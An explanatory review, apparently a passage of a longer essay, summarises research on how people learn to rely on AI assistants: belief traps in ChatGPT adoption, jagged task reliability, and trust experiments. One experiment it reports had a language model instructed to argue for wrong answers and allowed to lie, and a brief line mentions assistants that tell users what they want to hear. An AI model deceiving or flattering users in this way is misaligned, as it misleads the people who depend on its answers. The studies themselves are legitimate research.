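A slow learner reacts less to any single bad answer, but her experiences are so noisy that good and bad luck take hundreds of uses to cancel out. If many slow learners each used ChatGPT 100 times, luck alone would give their beliefs a standard deviation of 3.6 points, compared with 1.9 for fast learners. Some slow learners' beliefs would fall so low that they almost stopped using it. They would learn very little from their occasional visits after that, whereas fast learners in the same position would learn a lot.

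Ma and colleagues show the risks in a bar chart without giving the percentages. We can use the simulations to compare kinds of users, but not to estimate how many real people fell into a trap in 2023.

The model probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, because all its users are myopic. A forward-looking user with so much initial doubt and 16 searches a day would have a lot to gain from experimenting, and so would put up with more bad answers before giving up.

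### Why optimists are easier to correct

An example shows why experience corrects the two kinds of mistake unequally. Suppose a user gets 75% of answers right by her usual method. She expects a new assistant to be right 80% of the time and gives that expectation as much weight as five trials. She uses the assistant as long as she estimates its accuracy to be at least 75%, and she checks every answer.

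If the assistant is right 65% of the time, the user is too optimistic about it. She keeps using it at first, but every user in her position eventually sees enough mistakes to stop, on average after about seven uses.

If the assistant is really right 85% of the time, she should keep it. But there is a 15% chance that the first answer is wrong, which would lower her estimate to 67% and make her stop. Including those who stop after later runs of wrong answers, 45% of users in her position would abandon the better option for good. If they held the initial 80% estimate more firmly, giving it the weight of 20 trials, only 18% would give up. But a user who started with an estimate of 74% would never try the assistant.

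So with experience, users abandon bad products more reliably than they keep good ones, but this depends on their noticing errors. If the user noticed only half of the errors, the 65% accurate assistant would look 82.5% accurate to her, and she would have a 44% chance of never giving it up.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. They suggested it could explain behaviour that people usually attribute to risk aversion or a dislike of change. The bias remains even if people only choose an option less often after a bad experience, rather than abandoning it.

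*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* finds in simulations that learners are most likely to get stuck with the safe option when they give recent results a lot of weight or nearly always choose whatever looks best. Following the majority can bring a discouraged learner back to an option that others have found worthwhile. In the same way, someone who has given up on ChatGPT may try it again because her colleagues all use it.

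Laboratory evidence that people stay trapped by false first impressions is mixed. *The road not taken* reports an experiment in which about 300 people first formed a false impression of how two options were related to their outcomes, then chose freely between the options. The false impression affected their early choices, especially in one of the two groups. The effect faded as they kept choosing, and by the end neither group's estimates showed a significant bias. However, the participants had little to lose by trying the option they liked less, while someone with a deadline may be less willing to try an assistant again.

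### Training as a remedy

Ma and colleagues simulated a programme in which slow learners had to use ChatGPT a set number of times before choosing for themselves. After about 200 to 400 uses, their risk of being trapped was similar to that of fast learners. In the 2024 version of the paper, the number was 100 to 150.

A person would reach 400 uses in less than 25 days only by taking every search to ChatGPT. At the average rate of 1.2 uses a day, 200 to 400 uses would take about 6 to 11 months.

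Reading the news works much more slowly in the simulations. A slow learner who clicked on as many articles about AI as the average person in the sample, only about four a year, would need two to four years, or roughly 7 to 15 articles, to get a similar benefit. In the estimates, about six articles weigh as much as the prior belief, so a slow learner learns as much from one article as from 25 uses of ChatGPT.

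It's hard to believe that an article about ChatGPT is so informative about what one person will get out of using it. People may click on such articles when they are already becoming interested, in which case the article's estimated effect would include a change that was happening anyway. The estimate is also fragile because the data have only about one click per user.

Trials of real training have produced different results from the simulations. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on spotting legal issues. They randomly assigned the students to no AI, optional use of a language model, or the same option after about ten minutes of training. Among students with access, 41% of the trained group used the model, compared with 26% of the untrained group. The trained group also scored 0.27 grade points higher, about a third of a letter grade. Access without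 training didn't improve grades.

Ten minutes of training is far less experience than 200 uses. The training probably worked mostly by getting more students to use the model, though Chen and Bao warn that their estimates of this are imprecise. The result fits the idea that many students expected too little of AI, but they may also have lacked a good way to use it.

*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) tested encouragement and instruction separately. Gallegos built an assistant for an econometrics course at a Chilean university and ran two randomised trials with about 300 students. Before the midterm exam, some students received three messages that introduced the assistant and encouraged them to use it. The messages raised the share of students who said they had used it by 11 percentage points, but didn't change their marks or how valuable they thought it was.

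Before the final exam, a new random selection of students received emails on how to use the assistant as a tutor, which suggested asking for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions, and checking the answers. Students' ratings of its usefulness rose by 0.38 standard deviations and their exam results by 0.21. Their chance of passing rose by 12 percentage points.

The first trial is weak evidence that more use doesn't change beliefs, because the messages led only about one student in nine to become a user. Even if each new user's opinion had risen by one standard deviation, the group average would have risen by only 0.11 standard deviations, which is probably too small for a trial of this size to detect.

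In their simulation, Ma and colleagues treat training as extra experience with a product whose value to the user is fixed. But the emails in the second trial changed how students used the assistant, so they may have made it more valuable as well as changing what students thought of it. If so, a short lesson in how to use the assistant well could achieve more than hundreds of unguided attempts.

### How firm the estimates are

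Ma and colleagues re-estimated the model several times with different data or assumptions. The directions of the group differences mostly stayed the same, but the learning speeds calculated from each set of estimates varied. The table shows how many uses the baseline user needs before experience weighs as much as prior belief.

| Version of the model | Early optimist | Early pessimist |
|---|---|---|
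| Main estimates | 3 | 121 |
| Only searches for information | 5 | 155 |
| Only data from before GPT-4 | 4 | 188 |
| Without the most active 1% of users | 2 | 870 |
| Different list of news sites | 4 | 1,380 |
| Larger prior variance | 1 | 3,270 |

The figure for early optimists is small in every version, but the figure for early pessimists varies by a factor of 27. The standard errors in the individual versions greatly understate the real uncertainty, because they suggest that each figure is accurate to within about 15%.

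The last row is the most worrying. Assuming a larger prior variance should have little effect on this number, because the estimated signal variance should rise in proportion, but the number rose from 121 to 3,270. The average user had only about 118 uses in the whole period. After that many, a user who needed 3,270 would have moved less than 4% of the way from their first guess to the truth, so most of the change in their behaviour would be luck.

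A likely reason is that the records end too soon. The model estimates ChatGPT's true value to a user from how she behaves once she has finished learning, and many early pessimists were still far from that point after six months. The conclusion that some users learned much more slowly than others is therefore more reliable than the figure of 121, or the 200 to 400 uses of training derived from similar figures.

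The initial pessimism also depends on how one reads the data. The model gives every user the same starting belief, set at zero. The choice of zero is harmless, because adding the same amount to every value in the model would leave people's choices unchanged. But if older people expected less of ChatGPT than younger people did, that difference would appear in the model as a difference in value or learning speed.

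The records show that some people used ChatGPT more over time relative to search, and others used it less. A growing share for ChatGPT looks like users correcting their early pessimism about it, but better prompting or a better product would produce the same pattern. The estimates from before GPT-4 rule out that upgrade as the main explanation, but not OpenAI's smaller changes to ChatGPT.

The model also assumes that signals are unbiased, but some of the people estimated to gain a lot from ChatGPT may not have noticed its mistakes. The model infers ChatGPT's value from people's choices, and nobody checked whether they got better information.

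The finding that 79% of users started too optimistic may not apply to the wider public, because people with high hopes were probably the first to try ChatGPT. The analysis excluded the 10,366 people in the panel who never opened it, which matters more than its exclusion of the 42 who used it only once.

Many of those who did not use ChatGPT had probably heard of it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers*, surveyed workers in occupations exposed to AI about a year after the release. Almost all knew of ChatGPT, but only 41% had used it for work. Younger and less experienced workers were more likely to have used it, which agrees with the age pattern in the browsing records.

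### What has changed since 2023

The estimates describe people learning about older models, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Ma and colleagues simulated what it would take to lower a slow learner's risk of being trapped to that of a fast learner. ChatGPT's value to the slow learner would have to rise by 300% to 1,000%, or she would have to learn 10 to 50 times faster.

The first range is less demanding than it sounds, because the scale measures how people choose and isn't directly tied to the accuracy of the answers. If ChatGPT is worth 0.5 to someone and search is worth 1.5, a 300% increase in ChatGPT's value raises the share of searches she would take to it from 27% to 62%. ChatGPT may well have improved that much since 2023 for many kinds of question.

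People who gave up on early versions of ChatGPT may be slow to discover that it has improved. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* found in experiments that people adapted more slowly when an option got better than when it got worse, even if they could see the results of both options.

In early 2023, someone who went back to Google saw a page of links and learned nothing more about AI. ChatGPT can now search the web, and search engines often put an AI-written answer above the links, so people who avoid chatbots still get regular evidence about AI. This makes a complete belief trap less likely, although the evidence may mislead them if the search engine's AI is better or worse than the assistant they gave up.

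More people also start using AI because of school or work. Gallegos cites an estimate that about 70% of the world's higher-education students were using ChatGPT by mid-2024. Such users are at less risk of never trying AI than the 2023 panel was. They can still form a low opinion of it on one kind of task and apply that opinion to others. A model with a single value for ChatGPT cannot represent this.

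## One assistant used for many tasks

Users of a general-purpose AI assistant have to learn how accurate it is at each kind of task. Someone who has washed ten loads with a detergent has a fair idea how the eleventh will turn out, but ten good emails from an assistant are much weaker evidence that it can check a contract.

The overconfident user in the earlier example needed 20 trials to halve her error about an assistant. If she uses it for 20 kinds of task and learns about each one separately, she needs 400 trials to halve all her errors. At five uses a day, that takes 80 days instead of four if she spreads her uses evenly across the tasks. For a task that comes up once a month, halving her error would take 20 months, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then. She can learn faster only if her experience with one task teaches her how well the assistant does others.

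### Known points and gaps

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans lays tasks out along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at some points scattered at random along the line. Between two known points it draws a straight line from one answer to the other. The true answers follow a random walk, so the AI's estimate becomes less reliable further from a known point. For a task at distance a from the known point on one side and b from the known point on the other, the expected squared error is

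a × b / (a + b)

In a gap 8 units long, the error is zero at the ends and 2 in the middle. The average error over any gap is one sixth of the gap's length, or about 1.3 here.

Two quantities determine whether the assistant is worth using. The first, λ (lambda), is the density of known points: how many there are, on average, per unit of length. The other, q, is what the user gains from a right answer compared with her alternative, divided by what each unit of error costs her. It is low when mistakes are expensive. A user who cannot see where the known points are has to rely on the AI for every task or for none, and relying on it pays only if

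q ≥ 1/(3λ)

The right-hand side is the average error she will meet. Known points are 1/λ apart on average. But the nearest known point on each side of a randomly picked task is also 1/λ away on average, so the gap around that task averages 2/λ, and one sixth of that is 1/(3λ).

The average task sits in a gap twice as long as the average gap because longer gaps contain more tasks, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. Gans illustrates it with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre spans, which are stiff and safe, and 8-metre spans, which sag. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she can tolerate an average of 6 metres, an engineer who averages the spans will wrongly tell her to cross.

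Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average span the walker experiences falls to 3.4 metres, which she can accept, but she still spends 80% of her time on the longer spans. In the model, a larger AI system is likewise better everywhere than a smaller one, but just as uneven relative to its average.

A firm that chooses software by its test scores can make the engineer's mistake. Suppose λ is 1 and the firm's test gives every gap equal weight. The average error will be 1/6 on the test but 1/3 in employees' actual use. If q is 0.25, the firm will expect each use to bring a third of the benefit of an error-free answer, but for employees who rely on the assistant for everything, each use will on average leave them worse off by the same amount.

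This result assumes that the test weights gaps equally and that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, neither of which has to be true. A test built from real users' requests would measure the 6.8 directly. Developers also put most effort into the tasks that people bring most often, so users may run into the gaps less often than the model implies, and many test-writers pick questions because they are hard. The model shows how a good average score can mislead a user, but Gans does not fit it to data, so finding out whether current scores are too flattering would take measurement.

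### What the map is worth

A user who knows how reliable the assistant is on each task can accept its answers where the expected error is below q and use her alternative for the rest. The table compares her with a user who doesn't know this. The figures follow from Gans's formulas. A benefit of 1 would mean that every task gets an error-free answer.

| q, compared with 1/(3λ) | Share of tasks given to AI, without the map | Benefit | Share of tasks given to AI, with the map | Benefit |
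|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0% | 0 | 35% | 0.18 |
| Equal | 100% | 0 | 62% | 0.34 |
| Twice | 100% | 0.50 | 88% | 0.55 |
| Three times | 100% | 0.67 | 96% | 0.68 |

Learning which tasks the assistant does well can therefore raise or lower reliance. A user who would otherwise have avoided the assistant gives it about a third of her tasks, and one who would have given it everything keeps some back. When use falls, people may have learned what the assistant does badly, and they may be getting more out of it than before.

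The map is most useful to users near the threshold. For them, checking the assistant's reliability before each task would be worth up to a third of the benefit of an error-free answer. At three times the threshold, the same check would be worth only about a hundredth of that benefit.

### How fast the map can be learned

Gans also considers a user who learns the map by testing. She believes that similar tasks have similar reliability, and she always tests the task she is least sure about. After n tests, her uncertainty about that task is at most

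4 × s × γ / (n − n₀)

Here s is the noise in a single test, n₀ is the number of tests it takes to reduce her uncertainty to the level of that noise, and γ is the most she could learn about the whole map from n tests. The more slowly γ grows with n, the faster she learns. It grows slowly for a smooth map of a narrow set of tasks, and almost as fast as n for a rough map of tasks that differ in many ways.

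When a user is learning a single number, doubling the number of tests roughly halves the remaining variance. When the user is learning how an assistant's reliability varies across tasks, and it varies as roughly as a random walk, halving the bound on that variance takes about 4 times as many tests if tasks differ in one respect, 8 times as many if they differ in two and 16 times as many if they differ in three. A team that feeds the same form into the same prompt every day can therefore learn where the assistant fails, but someone who asks it about anything that comes up may never learn this.

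Gans calls this a speed limit on mastery, but the name is a little misleading. The inequality caps how uncertain a careful tester can remain, but it does not prove that nobody could learn faster. Real users probably learn more slowly than this tester, because hardly anyone at work seeks out the tasks they understand least.

Cautious users do the reverse and give the assistant only tasks they already think are safe. Suppose someone uses an assistant for emails but stopped asking it for spreadsheet formulas after some early mistakes. If the vendor releases a version that gets formulas right, she won't find out from using it for emails, and she won't benefit until she tries a formula again. This is the belief trap from the ChatGPT study applied to one part of a product. It is harder to spot because she may open the assistant every day and look like a satisfied user in any count.

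The result assumes that updates never make the assistant worse at anything, and that experience with one task is informative only about tasks within a fixed distance. She can still discover improvements in tasks close to those she already gives the assistant, since better emails might encourage her to try a report. How completely she is trapped depends on how far people generalise from one task to others.

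### How people fill in the gaps

People seem to generalise quite far from an AI's performance on one task, judging it by what humans find easy or hard. In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people treat an AI's failure at something easy for humans, or its success at something hard for humans, as strong evidence about its overall performance. A person who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may decide that it cannot be trusted with a tax question. That inference would be sound for a colleague, but an AI can fail at easy things and still do well overall. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore conclude that the habit distorts beliefs and can lead people to adopt AI too much or too little.

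*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports a study that collected such inferences directly, by showing people a model's answer to one question and asking whether it changed how well they expected the model to do on another. It also makes the theoretical point that a model that is better at every question can still leave its users worse off.

Suppose a user handles equal numbers of emails and contracts, and gets 75% of each right on her own. Assistant A gets 80% of emails and 40% of contracts right. Its emails are only slightly better than hers, so she keeps doing the contracts herself, and 77.5% of her work is right. Assistant B gets 95% of emails and 50% of contracts right. Its emails impress her so much that she gives it the contracts too, and her total falls to 72.5%. Assistant B is better at both tasks, but she is worse off with it unless she checks the contracts,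 in which case she would eventually notice the problem.

### Three tasks, one assistant

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Shreyan Biswas, Alexander Erlei and Ujwal Gadiraju measured how people's beliefs about an AI carry over between tasks. They recruited 240 American adults online and gave each of them ten trials of each of three tasks. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted the AI to answer correctly in 30% of grammar trials, 60% of travel trials and 90% of picture trials.

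In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. They could earn a bonus for good performance.

To compare these ratings with Bayes' rule, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firm each starting belief was. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 60% and would move to 64% after a right answer or 54% after a wrong one is giving her starting belief the weight of nine trials. Not everyone can answer such questions consistently. Of the 720 sets of answers, one per person per task, the main version of the later reanalysis used 440 to estimate the weight and applied the default of ten trials to another 216.

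Participants' ratings partly carried over from one task to the next. Those who finished one task with a rating 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Some of this could be because optimistic people give high ratings throughout. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with herself, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points and was not statistically significant. But that comparison is biased towards finding no carry-over even if one exists, because a participant who happens to start her second task with an unusually high rating will tend to finish it high and then start the third lower.

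The random order of the tasks gives better evidence. Each extra percentage point of AI accuracy in one task raised the starting rating in the next by about 0.09 points. A participant who had just watched the AI get nine of ten pictures right therefore started the travel task about 5 points higher than one who had just watched it get seven of ten sentences wrong. That is a small effect for a 60-point difference in accuracy, and part of it may be due to the tasks themselves, since the AI always did badly on grammar and well on pictures.

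General attitudes mattered at least as much. Participants started about 8 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of how readily they trust automation. Those who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire also expected more of the AI.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, because the tasks were unrelated. Outside the laboratory, some carry-over is sensible. A newer model is usually better than the old one at many tasks, so a user who sees it improve at one has reason to expect more of it at others. Carry-over also makes Gans's trap less absolute, since good experiences raise expectations of distant tasks a little, though five points will seldom be enough to bring back someone who has given up on a task.

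### From ratings to reliance

Participants who rated the AI higher let it answer more often. A rating 10 points higher went with about 20% higher odds of delegating, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. With the rating held constant, 10 points more confidence in one's own ability lowered the odds by about 14%. The link between ratings and delegation was strongest for grammar and weakest for pictures, where people delegated often anyway.

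This response is much more gradual than the complete switch in the simplest choice model. It also means carry-over had little effect on behaviour. If the link is causal, 5 extra points on the starting rating would raise a 50% chance of delegating by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Spillovers may be larger where people form stronger impressions than they can in ten trials.

The experiment made learning unusually easy because everyone saw the right answer immediately every time. It also included an AI that did worse than chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, and few people will have encountered performance that poor in an assistant they chose to use. The results are better evidence of how people respond to clear feedback than of how well calibrated they are in daily life.

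### Ratings that did not move

The original analysis found that people moved their ratings only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. In August 2026, the same three researchers reanalyzed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* to measure how often people changed their ratings at all. Participants gave exactly the same number before and after the feedback in 67.3% of trials, and moved by less than 5 points in 76.4%.

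The updating slope is how far ratings moved for each point of change that Bayes' rule prescribed. It was 0.494 across all ratings and 0.949 among the ratings that moved. Only a third of ratings moved, so the overall slope would have been about 0.32 if people were equally likely to change their rating after any outcome. It was probably higher because people were more likely to change their rating when the outcome surprised them.

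A person's belief can change without their rating changing, so the ratings alone don't show that people ignore most evidence and respond almost perfectly to the rest. Suppose a participant rounds her ratings to the nearest ten. Her belief starts at 70 and falls by 2 points after each of four wrong answers, to 68, 66, 64 and 62, so she gives ratings of 70, 70, 60 and 60. She appears to ignore three of the mistakes and overreact to the other one, even though she responded to all four equally.

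In this example, a researcher who looked only at the rating that changed would think she had reacted five times as strongly as she did. The figure of 0.949 has the same weakness because it leaves out the trials in which small changes did not show up. Biswas and colleagues therefore present it as a description of the ratings, not as a measure of how people learn.

Rounding distorts the overall average less. Her ratings fell by 10 points in total and her belief by 8, so over many trials the jumps roughly offset the pauses. Other habits would bias it. A participant who is tired of the question, or sees no reason to move a slider by a few points, may leave it where it is, and then the slope of 0.494 understates how much people learned.

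Some participants never changed their rating in any of the 30 trials, although the outcomes they saw were just as surprising as everyone else's. At the start of a task, their ratings were off by about 30 points on average, much like other people's. By the end, theirs were still off by 30, while the others' were off by 21. If the ratings reflect what they believed, these participants learned nothing from the outcomes they saw.

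Choices could help settle the matter. If someone's rating stays at 70 while she stops letting the AI answer, her belief has probably changed. The reanalysis does not model ratings and choices together, but it does show that the differences between people are partly stable. A flat line best described the ratings of 42 of the 240 participants in all three tasks, and those of 125 participants in none of the tasks. These classifications are rough because each task had only ten trials.

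The average learning speed is not enough for a forecast, because very different groups can have the same average. The user in the worked example expects 90% accuracy from an assistant that is right 70% of the time. Suppose she could get 75% right without it, and that there are two populations of users like her. In one, everyone updates at half the Bayesian rate. In the other, half the people update at the full Bayesian rate and the rest don't update at all. After the first trial, the average belief has moved by the same amount in both populations.

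The two populations then diverge. Where everyone learns at half speed, the typical user stops over-relying after about 300 trials. In the mixed population, half the users stop after about 60 trials and the rest never do. A forecaster who assumed that everyone learns at the same speed would expect over-reliance to disappear in both populations, and would be wrong about half the users in the mixed one.

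## AI advisers that are often wrong

Participants in the three-task experiment saw the right answer after every trial. People who use AI at home or at work often learn the answer late, only in part or never. A bad adviser may therefore influence people for much longer outside the laboratory.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and answered each again. The adviser was usually a language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that it might not always be correct.

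The AI established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the last question was one the student felt very unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get this feedback or not. Its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to the AI's answer on the last question. Confidence ranges from 0% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty).

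| Experiment | Feedback | Average confidence in own answer | Switched, if the AI had been right four times | Switched, if the AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on an AI that had always been wrong. Without it, the AI's record made no significant difference.

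Reliance fell to 21% only when the AI had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, the researchers had announced each mistake immediately, and the student was almost certain of an answer that was right. Without the announcements, 48% switched. Among the unsure students in Experiment 1, 61% switched even with the announcements, compared with the 40% that Jones and colleagues would expect by chance.

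Following a bad adviser can be reasonable for someone who is unsure. As the researchers interpret the scale, a student with 21% confidence has about a 60% chance of being right. Suppose she expected the AI to be right 80% of the time and gave that expectation the weight of 20 trials. Four mistakes would lower her estimate to 67%, so she should still take its advice. With a weight of only 10 trials, her estimate would fall to 57%, and she should keep her own answer.

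But a strong prior is probably only part of the explanation. The students in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong AI at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, so some of them seem to have followed an adviser they no longer trusted. Its arguments may have convinced them anyway. In Experiment 3, some students saw a one-line hint giving the AI's answer instead of having a conversation. Among those given feedback, 25% switched after four right hints and 6% after four wrong ones, far fewer than after conversations.

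Feedback also made students easier to mislead once the AI had a good record. In Experiment 3, 67% of those who had seen it proved right four times gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who got no feedback. Part of this difference may be because the feedback also showed students their own mistakes. The researchers had chosen the four earlier questions so that each student had confidently got two of them wrong.

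Experiment 4 compared AI with human advisers. Of its 386 adult participants, 263 answered questions with feedback and the rest acted as advisers. When the adviser disagreed on the first question, 83% switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question, so the result doesn't show that people prefer AI to experts.

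The 83% also overstates how readily people accept bad advice, because most of the advice on the first question was right. In the group whose AI was right half the time, 74% switched on the first question, but only 55% switched on the last question, after the AI had given two right and two wrong answers. In the group whose AI had been right all four times, 90% switched on the last question.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it more than they gain it. Their planned test found no significant rise in reliance after a good record, but it compared first advice that was mostly right with final advice that was right only half the time. An exploratory comparison between the 74% and the 90% allowed for this difference and did find a rise. Feedback can therefore move reliance in both directions within a few conversations.

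Feedback was less helpful for learning why the AI was wrong. Students in Experiment 1 thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong AI was making honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. The cause matters for later reliance, because an AI that makes honest mistakes about physics may still be dependable on other subjects.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

An AI that is often wrong can still be useful if it signals which answers are doubtful. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether 200 people could learn to read such signals. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour was more common and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for a correct judgement. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated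 confidence was the only useful clue.

The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but it expressed its confidence differently in each. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| The AI's stated confidence | Best rule for accepting its answer | Correct in first 10 trials | Correct in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
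| Too low | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with the equation

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The number b is a person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how much she attends to differences in its confidence. When the AI's stated confidence is 50%, its log-odds are zero and only b matters.

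At the start, participants believed that an AI stating 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. After 50 trials, their estimated belief had fallen to 13% with the overconfident AI and risen to 92% with the underconfident AI.

In the model, baseline trust (b) changes after each trial by a learning rate times the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI is right, 0 if it is wrong) and the believed accuracy. For the overconfident AI, the learning rate was 0.46 after mistakes and 0.29 after correct answers. If someone believed an answer had a 90% chance of being right, a mistake would lower b by 0.41, while a correct answer would raise it by only 0.03. Baseline trust therefore fell most after confident mistakes. For the underconfident AI, it rose most after correct answers that the AI had seemed unsure of.

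They learned how much attention to give differences in confidence mainly from the overconfident AI's correct answers and the underconfident one's mistakes.

The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that group still judged the AI correctly no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. They learned to ignore high confidence, which they had first treated as a good sign, but they didn't learn to trust the AI more when its confidence was lower.

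The clue in this experiment was unusually strong, because someone who used it perfectly would have judged 97% of the answers correctly. A chatbot that sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers gives users no such clue, however much feedback they get.

### When nobody announces the answer

Without feedback, people can also keep relying on AI too little. Kovach and colleagues showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces, asked how likely each person was to be over 21, and never told them the right answers. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before seeing its recommendation and 66% afterwards, so most of them would have done better by always following it. Their accuracy did not improve over the 160 rounds.

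In 78.6% of rounds, participants did not change their stated opinion. Some of this was reasonable, because the AI agreed with their first judgement in 62.5% of rounds.

Kovach and colleagues also told half the participants how accurate the AI was, which hardly affected how much they changed their opinions. But the other half guessed afterwards that the AI was right 67% of the time, so the true figure may not have surprised many people. Publishing an AI's accuracy might help users more when their expectations are further from the truth.

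These participants relied on the AI too little, while the students who talked to an always-wrong adviser relied on it too much. The form of the advice may explain part of the difference. The AI in the photograph experiment said only that a person was "more likely" over or under 21, which is similar to the one-line hints that few students followed. When people can't see whether an AI is right, their reliance may depend more on how persuasive it is than on how accurate it is.

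Reliance can also change even if the AI makes no mistakes. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions and an AI whose advice was always sound. Nobody learned whether they or the AI had been right. For one group, the AI abstained from advising on two randomly chosen decisions, although the researchers had told this group that it would advise when its input was likely to help. The other group got advice on every decision.

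Both groups got advice on the last two decisions. People who rated their own financial skills highly accepted 53% of this advice if their AI had abstained earlier, and 38% if it had always given advice. Everyone else accepted 68% if their AI had abstained and 73% if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

The self-rated experts who always received advice became less willing to take it. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted 57% of the advice early in the session and 41% later. Having the AI sometimes abstain seems to have prevented this decline, although the comparison is based on only 182 answers. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing so much advice. The experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

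Experts in this experiment used the AI tool less even though it had no mistakes for them to discover, so a forecaster cannot infer from falling use alone that experts have found a tool's mistakes. Outside the experiment, an AI that abstained when it was likely to be wrong would also make fewer mistakes. Wolczynski and colleagues left out that benefit to measure how people react to abstention itself.

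### Late and partial feedback

Many users get some feedback, but it comes late or is hard to interpret. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that doctors often don't learn whether a diagnosis was right, and financial advisers may wait years to see how an investment turns out. None of the four studies tested delayed feedback, but the learning model gives a rough idea of its effects.

The overconfident user in the earlier example is right 75% of the time on her own. With immediate feedback, she stops using the assistant after about 60 trials and makes three extra errors. If she uses it five times a day and each result takes 30 days to arrive, she will have used it 210 times by the time she has seen 60 results, and she will have made 10.5 extra errors. If the vendor replaces the model during that time, some of the results will be for a version she no longer uses.

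Results can also depend on much more than the AI's advice, so a bad result may be only weak evidence that the advice was bad. Suppose a job applicant thinks there is a 50% chance that an assistant gives good career advice, and that applications fail 80% of the time with good advice and 90% of the time with bad advice. One rejection lowers her estimate only to 47%, and five in a row lower it to 36%. Checking an assistant's answer against an announced correct answer gives much stronger evidence. If she thought an assistant was equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time, one mistake would lower her estimate of the chance that it was the more accurate kind from 50% to 17%.

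People can also get partial feedback from their own knowledge. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with students who received no feedback, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right but only 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet resisting wrong answers did not make them more sceptical of the always-wrong AI in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

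The experiment's design may be another reason. Each student had been right about two of the first four questions and wrong about two. An always-right AI and an always-wrong AI would each have agreed with her twice, so she couldn't tell them apart by how often they agreed with her.

In daily life, agreement between a user and an AI can be more informative. Suppose someone is right about 80% of the yes-or-no questions she feels sure of, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. An AI that is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 74% of these questions, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. With enough questions, she could tell which AI was more accurate without learning the answers.

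But judging an AI by how often it agrees with her works only if her confidence is justified. When people said they were at least 90% confident in their answers to Jones and colleagues' questions, they were right only 55% of the time. If she were right that often, the two AIs would agree with her 54% and 51% of the time, which is almost no difference. Agreement is also a poor guide to the accuracy of an assistant that tends to tell users what they want to hear.

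### From short experiments to daily use

Users can detect an adviser that is always wrong more easily than a real assistant, which is wrong only some of the time. An assistant that is right 70% of the time would get all four answers wrong in only about one of every 120 sets of four, and one that is right 95% of the time would make no mistakes in 81% of such sets. Even with immediate feedback, most users could not tell from a handful of conversations whether an assistant was 90% or 95% accurate.

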